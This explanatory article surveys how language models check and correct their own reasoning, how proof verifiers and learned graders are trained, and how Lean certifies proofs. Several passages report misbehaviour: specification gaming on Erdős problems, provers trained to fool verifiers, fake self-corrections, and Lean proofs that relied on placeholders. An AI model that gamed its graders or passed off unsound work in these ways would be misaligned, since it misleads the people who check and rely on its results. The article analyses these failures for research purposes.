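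Without the answer key, accuracy fell in almost every case. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three quarters of the GSM8K problems, and when it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. They also suggest that a request for review acts as an extra prompt that leads the model away from its best answer. On CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options are often somewhat relevant, asking a model to look for problems can be enough to lead it to another option.

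The size of the effect depends on the model and the wording of the request. The GPT-4 figures come from 200 questions per test, so its four-point drop on GSM8K after one review amounts to eight questions. When the researchers asked the newer GPT-4-Turbo only to verify its answer and explain, its accuracy on GSM8K barely changed, from 91.5% to 91.0%. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 36.5% after two reviews with a prompt to report any serious problems. These results suggest that reviewing didn't help these models and badly hurt some of them.

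Reviewing answers also uses computation that could be used to generate more independent answers. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debating for two rounds wrote nine responses per problem and scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%. Another reported gain from review disappeared when Huang and colleagues improved the original instructions. The earlier work, on a writing task with set requirements, had stated those requirements fully only when asking for corrections. Once the first prompt included them, the first attempts scored 81.8 and the revised ones scored 75.1.

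### Checking facts separately

Meta had some success with a more structured kind of review. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, split the work into four parts:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would check the facts in it.
3. It answers these questions.
4. It writes a revised response, using the answers.

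In the paper's example, a user asks for politicians born in New York, and the model's draft includes Hillary Clinton. The model then generates a question about where she was born, answers "Chicago", and removes her from the list. It could already produce the correct birthplace but didn't use it when writing the draft.

If the draft is still in the prompt when the model answers the checking questions, the model tends to repeat the draft's mistakes. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore tried a two-step version, in which the model gets only the questions, and a "factored" version, in which it answers each question in a separate prompt.

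They tested these on Llama 65B with 56 list questions of the form "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" In ordinary use, 17% of the names were right. This rose to 29% when the model planned and answered the checks in a single prompt, with the draft in view, and to 36% with the two-step version. The improvement came from shorter lists, with the average number of wrong names per answer falling from 2.95 to 0.68 and right names from 0.59 to 0.38. On a harder set of lists, the factored version kept nearly all the right names (0.52 against 0.55) and cut the wrong ones from 4.05 to 1.52. On 418 questions with several short answers each, the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of the right answers it gave, rose from 0.39 to 0.48.

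These results don't contradict Google DeepMind's. Splitting up the check gives the model an easier task than the original one, because a short question about one person's birthplace is easier to answer than a request for a long list. A multi-step argument may be harder to split up. The method also can't supply a fact that the model never learned. If the model has wrongly learned that someone was born in Boston, it will probably repeat the error when asked again. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that in engineering, where details are specialised and change often, checks made without outside data may approve a wrong response.

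### Training a model to correct itself

Models may have been bad at reviewing their work because nobody had trained them to do it. A year after its negative result, Google DeepMind tested this idea with SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning). In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first tried the obvious approach of collecting examples of corrections and training the model to imitate them. They tested the model on MATH, giving it two attempts per problem, with a standard instruction between attempts saying that there might be an error.

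| Training examples | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong changed to right | Right changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| The model's own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers left unchanged | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
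| The same, plus right answers left unchanged | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

The untrained model corrected about one in ten of its wrong answers and made three in ten of its right ones wrong. Training on successful corrections made it even more likely to change right answers, because the training examples contained only changes that helped. Adding examples in which right answers were left unchanged solved that problem, but the second attempt then never changed a result, as the last row of the table shows.

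Kumar and colleagues identify two reasons for these failures. First, the examples contain the mistakes of the model that produced them. A trained model makes different mistakes, so learning to correct those in the examples doesn't help it correct its own. Second, when training rewards a correct final answer, the easiest way for the model to get one is to make its first attempt as good as possible and then leave it unchanged.

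SCoRe addresses the mismatch by having the model practise on its own current mistakes, with an answer checker supplying the reward. It addresses the second problem by training in two stages. The first stage rewards correct second attempts, while a penalty keeps first attempts close to the original model's. The model can't raise its score by perfecting its first attempt, so it has to learn to revise. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improving from the first to the second. The checker is used only during training, so at test time the model has to judge for itself whether its answer is wrong.

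On MATH, the original model's accuracy fell by 11.2 percentage points between its first and second attempts. After SCoRe, it rose by about 4.4 points. The paper's headline gain of 15.6 points is the difference between these two changes. This is an important result, even though the second attempt now improves accuracy only a little. On HumanEval, a programming test, the same measure improved by 9.1 points.

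One of the paper's examples shows a real correction. The model has to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. On its first attempt, it calculates the product, 192, and wrongly gives the remainder as 1. On its second, it replaces 8 with 1, which has the same remainder when divided by 7, gets 24, and correctly answers 3. The model switches to a method that makes the error easier to avoid, without finding the error in its first calculation.

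### What reasoning models do after their first answer

Reasoning models check their work without being asked. Their chains of thought often reach an answer and then continue at length, testing it and trying other methods. Measurements by several groups suggest that these checks achieve rather little.

*First Try Matters* (2025) used a language model to find every candidate answer in the chains of thought of eight reasoning models, then compared the first candidate with the final answer. The text after the first candidate made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the total length but raised accuracy by 1.4% to 3.5%, so the first candidate accounted for most of the final accuracy.

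*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) examined self-checks by R1 and QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen team. The checks R1 made after answering corrected only five wrong answers, and all five corrections were to formatting. QwQ's corrected none and made three right answers wrong. Most checks repeated the earlier reasoning and added little that could have revealed a mistake. When a model did start again, it often had not identified what had gone wrong.

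This is still better than in 2023, when a review often lowered scores by several points. The comparison is loose, though, because Huang and colleagues asked for a review in a new prompt, while a reasoning model's checks are part of the text it has learned to write. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) also notes that, in its own tests of reasoning models, asking for a revision adds one more review to the deliberation the model has already done, so the result can't show what the reasoning training itself changed.

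Long chains of thought may still be useful despite these findings, because a model can correct itself before it reaches its first candidate answer, and counting from that answer misses those corrections. Some indirect evidence suggests that they matter. In DeepSeek's tests on the AIME, GPT-4o, which doesn't write long chains of thought, scored 9.3% with one attempt and only 13.4% when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers. R1 scored 79.8% with one attempt. DeepSeek attributes the gap to R1's ability to build on and revise earlier work within a single attempt, but R1 also had extensive training in mathematics, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

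*FoE* (2026) tested this more directly by inserting a remark into a model's chain of thought that there was an error. While the model was still on its first solution, 67.1% of its responses were real corrections and 32.4% were what the paper classes as fake ones. In later solutions to the same problem, fake corrections and refusals to correct became more common than real corrections, and the models reflected less often and less deeply. But a model working alone isn't told that there is an error.

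Models can find the error at least some of the time. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) planted a single mistake in chains of arithmetic and in solutions to equations, then asked a small Qwen model to find the earliest wrong step. The model identified the exact step in a noticeable share of cases. This was about as easy as the task gets, because the problems were short and tidy, with one known mistake.

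Early mistakes do the most damage. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) collected 64 chains of thought per question and found that the first step strongly influenced the final answer, especially on complex questions, where models had trouble recovering from a bad start. Models wrote about as much after a first step that was already enough to get the answer as they did after a bad one. The trouble recovering would explain why starting afresh can help where more checking doesn't. DeepSeek found that R1 sometimes gets stuck on a wrong path, and that taking the most common of 64 separate answers raised its AIME score from 79.8% to 86.7%. At least one of the 64 answers was right on 90% of the problems.

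*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a finding by Li (2026) that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones do. The proposed explanation is that weak models make many careless slips, which a second look can catch, while strong models make few, so their remaining errors are deeper. A low self-correction rate could therefore partly reflect progress, and comparing models by that rate alone would be misleading.

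Such studies need access to the full chain of thought, which OpenAI has hidden since o1. Much of the evidence therefore comes from open models such as R1 and QwQ, which are well over a year old. The newest closed models may check themselves better, but these experiments can't show whether they do.

### What a tool or a separate checker adds

Whether a review helps depends on the share of wrong answers it corrects and the share of right answers it spoils. The second matters more as a model gets better. If a model is right 90% of the time and its reviews spoil one right answer in 20, those reviews lose 4.5 percentage points of accuracy. Only 10% of the original answers are wrong, so the reviews would have to correct 45% of them to make up the loss.

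A reliable outside check can keep a model from changing right answers. The answer key did this for GPT-3.5. In programming, tests can serve much the same purpose, since the model keeps code that passes and works on code that fails. The tests also provide new information, such as an error message or an unexpected output. When a model simply rereads its own answer, it has the same weights and text as before, so whatever led to the mistake is probably still there.

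A separate model falls somewhere in between. If it was trained on human labels, as OpenAI's process scorer was, it has learned from information that the writing model may lack. If it is another copy of the writing model, it is likely to miss the same errors, although Meta found that hiding the draft from it helps. In either case its verdict is a prediction, and a model in training may learn to exploit its mistakes. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts this with a check written as a program, such as one confirming that a step's output is of the specified type. Such a check needs no human labels, and its result is "checked rather than predicted". It is also narrow, since a step can produce the right type of output and still be wrong.

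A model may also fail to fix a mistake it knows about. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Olausson and colleagues (2023) in which even strong models failed to fix their programs when given partial feedback, such as the test cases without the desired results. A failed test shows that the program is wrong, but the model still has to find out why.

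## How can an answer be checked when there is no answer key?

R1 learned from questions whose answers a program could check, and SCoRe, Google DeepMind's self-correction training, also relied on an answer checker. But matching a stored answer doesn't show that the argument is sound, and a proof usually has no final number to compare. Suppose two students are asked to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. One writes the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1 and adds them to get 2(a + b + 1), which is even. The other concludes it from two examples, 3 + 5 = 8 and 7 + 9 = 16. Both students end with the statement they were asked to prove, but only the algebra proves it, so a grader has to read the arguments to tell them apart.

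When there is no answer key, a developer can have the model write its proofs in a formal language such as Lean. But mathematicians write most of their proofs in ordinary language, so DeepSeek, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also worked on language models that can grade ordinary prose.

### Training a model to grade proofs

DeepSeek has described its method in the most detail. For DeepSeekMath-V2, which came out in November 2025, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, favouring olympiads and newer problems that explicitly ask for a proof. An existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a random sample:

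- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, with every step justified;
- 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or missing details;
- 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap.

Under the grading instructions, a proof that cites a theorem from a paper gets full marks only if it also proves that theorem. This rule suits olympiad problems, but hardly any research paper would meet it.

DeepSeek used these scores to train a verifier, a language model that reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults it finds, and gives one of the three scores. As long as the response has the required format, its reward is:

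reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

If the expert scored a proof 0, the verifier receives a reward of 1 for also scoring it 0, 0.5 for scoring it 0.5, and 0 for scoring it 1.

This reward does not depend on the faults that the verifier describes, so a verifier that gives a bad proof a score of 0 because of an imaginary mistake gets the same reward as one that finds the real mistake.

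To discourage the verifier from inventing faults, DeepSeek trained a meta-verifier, a model that checks the verifier's criticism. Experts scored some of the verifier's analyses on whether the alleged faults existed and justified the mark, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their scores. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so that a correct mark with an invented justification could earn nothing.

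On a validation set, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its marks stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier supplied both these quality scores and the training reward, so new expert ratings would have been better evidence that the verifier had stopped reporting nonexistent faults.

### Rewarding a model for marking itself accurately

DeepSeek next trained a proof generator, with the verifier's mark as its reward. The generator still overrated its own proofs, so Shao and colleagues had it follow each proof with a written critique and a mark of its own, and rewarded both parts:

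reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The proof score is the verifier's mark. The self-assessment score is the product of a score for the quality of the critique and an agreement score, which is 1 minus the difference between the generator's own mark and the verifier's. The table shows the total when the critique gets full marks.

| Verifier's mark | Generator's own mark | For the proof | For the self-assessment | Total |
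|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1 |

A worthless proof earns a reward of 0.24 if the generator marks it 0, and nothing if it marks it 1. A complete proof earns at least 0.76 whatever mark the generator gives it, so deliberately writing bad proofs and marking them 0 is a worse strategy. The generator earns the most by finding and repairing faults before it finishes, which is what DeepSeek wanted.

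This formula doesn't teach the generator to state calibrated confidence. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a proof is complete and a 30% chance that it is worthless. Under the Brier score, the best report would be 0.7. Under this formula, the expected self-assessment score is 0.7 for a mark of 1, 0.5 for a mark of 0.5, and 0.3 for a mark of 0. The best mark is therefore 1, as it is whenever the chance of a complete proof is above half, so a mark of 1 means only that the proof is more likely right than wrong. DeepSeek gets a finer measure by averaging the marks from many separate analyses of the same proof.

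### Labels without people, and 64 checks per proof

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and people needed more time to label its proofs. DeepSeek gradually automated the labelling:

1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier judges several times whether the fault is real. The analysis counts as valid if most of these judgments confirm it.
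3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest mark are valid, the proof gets that mark. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets 1. DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

This works because confirming an alleged fault is easier than finding one. A reader who overlooks a missing case in a proof can often see it once someone points it out. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels entirely replaced human ones. Shao and colleagues report that, in quality checks, the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

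The finished model can both write and check proofs. On the hardest problems, it starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times, which produces 4,096 analyses before any revision. It then takes the 64 proofs with the highest average scores, selects eight analyses of each (preferably ones that report faults), and writes one revised proof per analysis, so a round can produce 512 new proofs. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

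How much the repetition helps depends on why the verifier misses errors. If each check has an independent 10% chance of catching a particular error, at least one of 64 checks will catch it 99.9% of the time. With a 1% chance per check, that falls to 47%. If the verifier has never learned that a certain kind of step is invalid, it may approve the step all 64 times.

### The results, and who graded them

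DeepSeek used two kinds of grader for its tests. One test was IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style proof problems from Google DeepMind, half basic and half advanced.

| Test | Result | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, a North American contest for undergraduates | 11 of 12 solved, 118 of 120 points | Experts |
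| IMO-ProofBench | Ahead of Google's gold-medal model on the basic half, "competitive" on the advanced half | DeepSeek's experts for its own model; Google DeepMind's published scores for the others |
| IMO Shortlist 2024, 31 problems | Marks rose with repeated revision | DeepSeek's verifier |
| 91 in-house problems | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek's verifier |

The rows with expert graders are much stronger evidence, because a model that had only learned what its verifier scores highly would also do well in the last two rows. The Putnam score is well above the best human score of 90, but the contestants had six hours and the model could draft and revise hundreds of proofs for each problem. Both 2024 contests had been public for about a year, so the training data may have contained solutions.

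On the competition problems, the proofs that experts accepted in full had passed all 64 checks. When the model didn't fully solve a problem, it typically identified the real faults in its own proof. This matters more to users than the medal does, because it suggests that on problems of this kind, the model's approval of a proof is evidence that the proof is correct.

### Aletheia's generator, verifier and reviser

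Google DeepMind built a similar checking loop for research mathematics. Its agent, Aletheia, runs on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Google's model that explores several ideas in parallel. As Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, describe it, a generator writes a solution, a verifier examines it and a reviser makes repairs. All three work by calling a Gemini model. Luong and Mirrokni (2026), in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, give the verifier's three possible decisions:

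- if the solution is correct, Aletheia returns it;
- if it needs minor fixes, the reviser changes it and the verifier looks again;
- if it has a critical flaw, the generator starts over.

Aletheia stops after a preset number of attempts and can then report that it has found no solution. Google DeepMind considers this a key feature, because a mathematician may need hours to find the mistake in a plausible wrong proof.

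The developers had noticed that when they removed the model's chain of thought and asked it separately about the finished solution, it could recognise flaws it had missed while writing. Feng and colleagues suggest that training may encourage a model to guess or bluff, or that a long chain of thought may lend misleading support to a wrong conclusion. The second explanation would fit what Meta found when it hid a draft from the model answering questions about it.

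Human experts gave Aletheia 95.1% on the 30 advanced problems of IMO-ProofBench, against 65.7% for the Deep Think version that had reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. InfoQ (2026) gives a lower figure for Aletheia, about 91.9%. Aletheia returned solutions to 29 of the problems and scored 98.3% on those. Much of the gain came from a better underlying model, but Aletheia also beat Deep Think when Deep Think used the same model and a similar or larger amount of computation. On an internal set of PhD-level exercises, Aletheia returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems, and more than 82% of those solutions were right. Google DeepMind wrote both sets of problems and ran both tests.

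Research problems also require knowledge of the literature, so Aletheia can search the web. After extensive training in using search, the model rarely invented papers, but it still misreported real ones. In one example, it attributed a "classical result" about prime factors to a real 1976 paper by Galambos that doesn't contain it. Such an error is harder to catch than an invented title because someone has to read the paper.

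Other groups have built similar loops. Feng and colleagues cite Huang and Yang (2025), whose hand-built loop of solver and verifier raised GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares another such agent, Rethlas, to a mathematician working with a referee.

### Seven hundred open problems

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician, keeps a database of the many unsolved questions left behind by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on all 700 that the database then listed as open. The verifier narrowed the results to 212 candidate solutions, which mathematicians graded. They found 12 too ambiguous to mark and sorted the other 200 as follows.

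| Verdict | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct and meaningful | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two thirds of the solutions that passed Aletheia's own checks were wrong. Feng and colleagues describe the 50 beside-the-point solutions as a form of specification gaming, which is closely related to reward hacking. When a question was loosely worded, the model tended to choose the interpretation easiest to answer, even when an expert would have known that Erdős couldn't have meant it. A verifier that checks each step of the argument can easily miss this, because every step may be valid.

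Nine of the 13 problems that Aletheia meaningfully solved already had published solutions. Aletheia found five of those solutions in the literature and solved the other four problems independently. Of the remaining four problems, it solved two outright and two in part, and the experts judged that none of these four solutions would make a research paper by itself. Aletheia's best independent result was on a different problem. With no human help on the mathematics, it worked out a family of constants in arithmetic geometry called eigenweights, and Google DeepMind rates the result as publishable.

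The same design scored 98% on olympiad problems and 31.5% on Erdős problems. The Erdős run used a weaker model than the January 2026 one, but the difficulty of the problems also matters, because a verifier's approvals are less reliable when fewer of the solutions it checks are correct. Suppose a verifier approves 90% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If 50 out of 100 solutions are correct, it approves 45 correct and 2.5 wrong ones on average, so about 95% of the solutions it approves are correct. If only one in 100 is correct, the same verifier approves an average of 0.9 correct and about 5 wrong ones, so only about 15% are correct.

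Repeated attempts make it more likely that the verifier will approve a wrong solution. If each wrong solution has a 5% chance of approval and the generator produces ten of them, the chance that at least one is approved is about 40%. Hard problems usually produce more wrong attempts, so a loop that runs until the verifier approves needs a stricter verifier for them than for easy ones.

Google DeepMind also ran plain Deep Think on the 13 problems that Aletheia had solved meaningfully. Deep Think solved eight, using about twice as much computation as Aletheia. The comparison favours Aletheia because it includes only problems that Aletheia solved, which leaves out any that only Deep Think could solve.

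### First Proof

A fairer test needs new problems with known but unpublished answers. In *First Proof*, eleven mathematicians provided ten such problems from their own research (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They released the problems on 5 February 2026 and planned to publish their solutions on 13 February. They didn't intend the challenge as a formal benchmark, and its rules left room for interpretation.

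Google DeepMind pasted the ten FirstProof problems into two versions of Aletheia, which used different Gemini models. According to *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026), nobody intervened while the agents worked. Deep Think then reviewed each solution under a fixed prompt, marked it correct, fixable or wrong, and rewrote it where necessary. Both versions ended up with solutions to the same six problems and none to the other four.

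For each of the six problems, a majority of the experts consulted judged the better solution correct. They were unanimous on five. On the other, problem 8, five of seven experts rated the solution correct and two considered it incomplete. They largely agreed about the mathematics but disagreed over whether an argument this sketchy met the standard of "publishable after minor revisions".

Each version did less well on its own. Version A solved four of its six problems correctly, with a critical flaw in problem 7 and an inadequate solution to problem 8. Version B misread a term in problem 5 but solved the other five, if its solution to problem 8 is counted as correct. The Google DeepMind team acknowledges that it used its own expertise to choose between the versions, so the headline result of six out of ten reflects both the agents' autonomous work and the experts' choices. The team also arranged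 the grading, and some of the mathematicians had ties to Google.

The error in problem 7 shows what these checks can miss. The argument used a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape of a space. The rule holds only if the space is finite in a certain sense, which the problem did not guarantee. Aletheia's verifier approved the argument. The final review marked it as fixable and revised it, but left the fatal error in place. This problem also took far more computation than any earlier one, partly because solutions needed more attempts to pass the verifier.

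OpenAI tried the same ten problems with an unreleased model that was still in training. It says in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five of its attempts, on problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, have a high chance of being correct. It initially believed its proof of problem 2 was correct too, but concluded that it was wrong after the organisers published their commentary and other mathematicians examined the proof.

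People were much more involved in OpenAI's attempt.

| | Aletheia | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a submitted proof | 6 | 10 |
| Judged correct | 6, one of them disputed | At least 5 likely, by OpenAI's estimate |
| Human help during the work | None | Suggestions to retry promising strategies; requests to clarify proofs after expert feedback |
| Choice between attempts | People chose between two versions | People chose the best of a few for some problems |

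OpenAI also passed proofs back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification and style, and it concedes that the process fell short of a controlled evaluation. The two scores therefore don't show which company's model was better. The results on individual problems do suggest different strengths, since OpenAI's model produced likely proofs of problems 4 and 6, where Aletheia returned nothing, and Aletheia proved problem 2, where OpenAI's proof failed.

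Aletheia also saved experts work by returning nothing for some problems. Its better set of solutions gave a mathematician six proofs to read, perhaps one of which needed repair. OpenAI's ten solutions included one that the company had wrongly trusted and several that were still under review a week after it posted them. Feng and colleagues suspect that many researchers would accept fewer solutions if they were more reliable, because experts have little time to check them.

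### OpenAI's olympiad model and the "universal verifier"

OpenAI has disclosed less about how it trains models to write proofs. Its experimental model scored 35 of 42 points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It worked under the students' time limits, in two sessions of four and a half hours, without internet access or other tools. Three former medallists of the competition graded its proofs, which OpenAI posted online.

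In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Alex Wei and Sheryl Hsu, two of the three researchers on the project, outline their method. They used reinforcement learning on a general-purpose reasoning model and, towards the end, let it work for hours instead of minutes. Hsu lists "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers" among the techniques that contributed most, but doesn't explain how the grading worked.

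The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, which draws on reporting by The Information, says OpenAI used a "universal verifier" for the olympiad model. This verifier automatically rates the quality of answers, even in subjective tasks such as creative writing. If so, OpenAI may have used a learned grader to supply the reward, as DeepSeek did. But the article doesn't explain what the verifier was trained on, how often it was wrong or what stopped the model from exploiting it.

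The model gave no answer to the sixth olympiad problem, which Wei presents as an early sign of a model knowing what it doesn't know. This is encouraging, but it is only one problem. Seven months later, OpenAI used a different model to attempt First Proof and submitted a proof for every question.

### Graders for other subjects

Reinforcement learning has worked best where a program can mark the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a "much better version" of its Olympic math gold model* quotes Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, who argues that how easily people can automate a task depends on how well they can verify it. Developers are trying to widen the range of tasks that count as verifiable by using models as graders.

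The easiest extension is to subjects that have an answer key but no fixed wording. Suppose the reference answer to an economics question is "because demand fell". A program that compares text would reject "customers were buying less", although it means the same thing. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that simple matching rules like this are useful in surprisingly few cases, even in structured subjects, and that training with them can get worse as more free-form questions are added.

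The team replaced the rules with a language model that takes the question, the reference answer and the new answer as input and gives a soft reward. A probable match might earn 0.8, where a rule could give only 0 or 1. When given a reference answer, strong language models agreed closely with human graders, so the team could use the models' judgments in place of human labels. Using a 7-billion-parameter grader, they trained a model of the same size that beat the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 by 8.6%. This is good evidence that the rewards were useful for training, but it doesn't directly measure how often the grader was wrong. The method also still needs someone to supply the reference answers.

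When there is no reference answer, a developer can write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer. DeepSeek's three levels for grading proofs are a short rubric. A rubric for a medical answer might include whether it mentions a dangerous drug interaction and tells the patient when to see a doctor. A model can judge specific criteria like these more consistently than it can judge whether an answer is good. But an answer can meet every criterion and still be poor. Similarly, Aletheia's 50 technically correct solutions answered Erdős's questions as worded but missed their point.

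Sometimes part of the work can be checked mechanically even though the whole can't. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* describes how Gemini worked on a problem about gravitational radiation from cosmic strings by proposing formulas and writing programs to test them numerically. When a test failed, the model received the error message and tried again. The tests eliminated more than 80% of roughly 600 candidates early on, so nobody had to spend time on those, though a formula that passes may still be wrong.

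### Can a model learn to fool its grader?

The main objection to using reinforcement learning with a learned grader is that a convincing mistake can score as well as a correct proof. In January 2025, DeepSeek left learned models that score individual reasoning steps out of R1's training because it expected R1 to exploit them. But ten months later, it trained DeepSeekMath-V2 on rewards from a learned verifier.

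OpenAI had deliberately produced the effect in 2024. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), its researchers paired a strong model, the prover, with a much weaker verifier. In some rounds they rewarded the prover for correct answers that the verifier accepted, and in others for wrong answers that fooled it. The prover fooled the verifier easily at first, but the verifier learned to spot some of the subtle mistakes as training went on. The Decoder reports that the final solutions remained highly accurate and were much easier to understand. This supports training the verifier along with the generator, but the researchers knew which answers were right, so they could always tell when the verifier had been wrong.

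DeepSeek also retrains its verifier, using proofs from the latest generator. At first, experts labelled these proofs, so a proof with an error the verifier had missed could become a correctly labelled training example. In the last two rounds, the verifier and meta-verifier produced the labels. The meta-verifier reviews only the faults the verifier reports, so it can catch false alarms but not errors the verifier misses. If every analysis misses an error, the proof gets a score of 1, and the next verifier is trained to approve similar proofs.

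The generator's reward has the same weakness. If the verifier wrongly gives a flawed proof a score of 1, a generator that correctly scores its own proof 0 receives a reward of 0.76, while one that scores it 1 receives a reward of 1. The reward meant for accurate self-assessment therefore rewards agreement with the verifier, which is accurate only when the verifier is right.

The expert grading is the best evidence that the generator did not mostly learn to write persuasive nonsense. Of the contest proofs that passed all 64 checks, mathematicians confirmed nearly all from the Putnam and five of the six from the IMO. I think this rules out the generator getting wrong proofs past the verifier on a large scale at contest level. Contest proofs are relatively easy to check, though, because they are a few pages long and use standard methods that appear many times in the training data.

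Answers to research problems are harder to check, as the Erdős results show. Google DeepMind doesn't describe training Aletheia's generator against its verifier, so the wrong solutions may not have come from the generator learning to persuade the verifier. Repeated attempts can have a similar effect, because the solutions the verifier accepts include the mistakes it is worst at detecting.

A checker that works differently may catch different mistakes. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested an agent that checks proofs step by step, using Aletheia's two solutions to problem 7 of First Proof, one correct and one flawed. The agent rejected the flawed solution in nine of ten runs. In the tenth, it marked the faulty step as valid at the start without examining it carefully. With the correct solution, it raised two possible flaws, investigated and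 dismissed both, and accepted the proof. The researchers had edited the flawed solution so that the agent would focus on the real error, removing a second argument that depended on the first and adding a missing condition. Checking the original text without anyone knowing where the error was would have been harder.

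## What does a machine-checked proof guarantee?

The language models that graded proofs for DeepSeek and Google DeepMind sometimes approved a false step. Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics, provides a much stronger check because it accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from definitions and axioms. But someone still has to make sure that the formal statement given to Lean is the one the mathematician meant.

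### A statement, a proof and a kernel

Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem add_nothing (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := rfl
```

The text before `:=` names the theorem and states that n + 0 equals n for every natural number n. The proof comes after it and uses `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which means that the two sides are the same once Lean applies the definitions. Lean defines addition by two rules, n + 0 = n and n + (k + 1) = (n + k) + 1, and the first rule proves this theorem directly.

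Now swap the two numbers:

```
theorem nothing_add (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := rfl
```

Lean rejects this, although the statement is true. Neither rule applies to 0 + n while n is unknown, so `rfl` isn't enough. A proof by induction works. The first rule gives 0 + 0 = 0, and if 0 + k = k, the second rule gives 0 + (k + 1) = (0 + k) + 1 = k + 1. A rejection means the proof fails, but the theorem may still be true.

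Lean converts a proof, however it was written, into a fully detailed form, and a small program called the kernel checks that form against the statement being proved. The IT firm noze explains in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) that the kernel's check is the same whoever wrote the proof. A reader has to trust the kernel, but not the model that wrote the proof.

A Lean file can compile without proving its theorem. The word `sorry` makes Lean accept a step without proof, and mathematicians use it to mark gaps they plan to fill. An axiom declaration adds a new assumption, and if that assumption is a contradiction, Lean will accept a proof of any statement, because everything follows from a contradiction. Most mathematics in Lean rests on three standard axioms. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on and shows whether its proof, or any result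 it uses, contains `sorry`. The shortcut `native_decide` uses Lean's compiler for part of the checking, so the reader has to trust a lot more code.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit of 44 compiled proofs from one model on one benchmark. The audit rejected 19 of them because they relied on a placeholder of this kind.

### How models learn to prove theorems in Lean

Lean suits reinforcement learning because it can check a proof of any formal statement without an answer key. Google DeepMind built AlphaProof on this idea, but first had to create enough formal statements to train on.

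1. **Translation.** A Gemini model turned about a million written problems into some 80 million formal statements, with many versions of each problem.
2. **Search.** At each point in a proof, Lean shows what remains to be proved. AlphaProof's network suggests next steps and estimates how much work each would leave, and a search explores the promising ones. If a step splits the problem into cases, AlphaProof has to prove every case.
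3. **Reinforcement learning.** When Lean accepts a proof or a disproof, training makes the network more likely to choose similar steps again.
4. **Training on variants.** For a hard problem, AlphaProof generates many related statements, such as special cases and generalisations, and learns from these while it works on the original.

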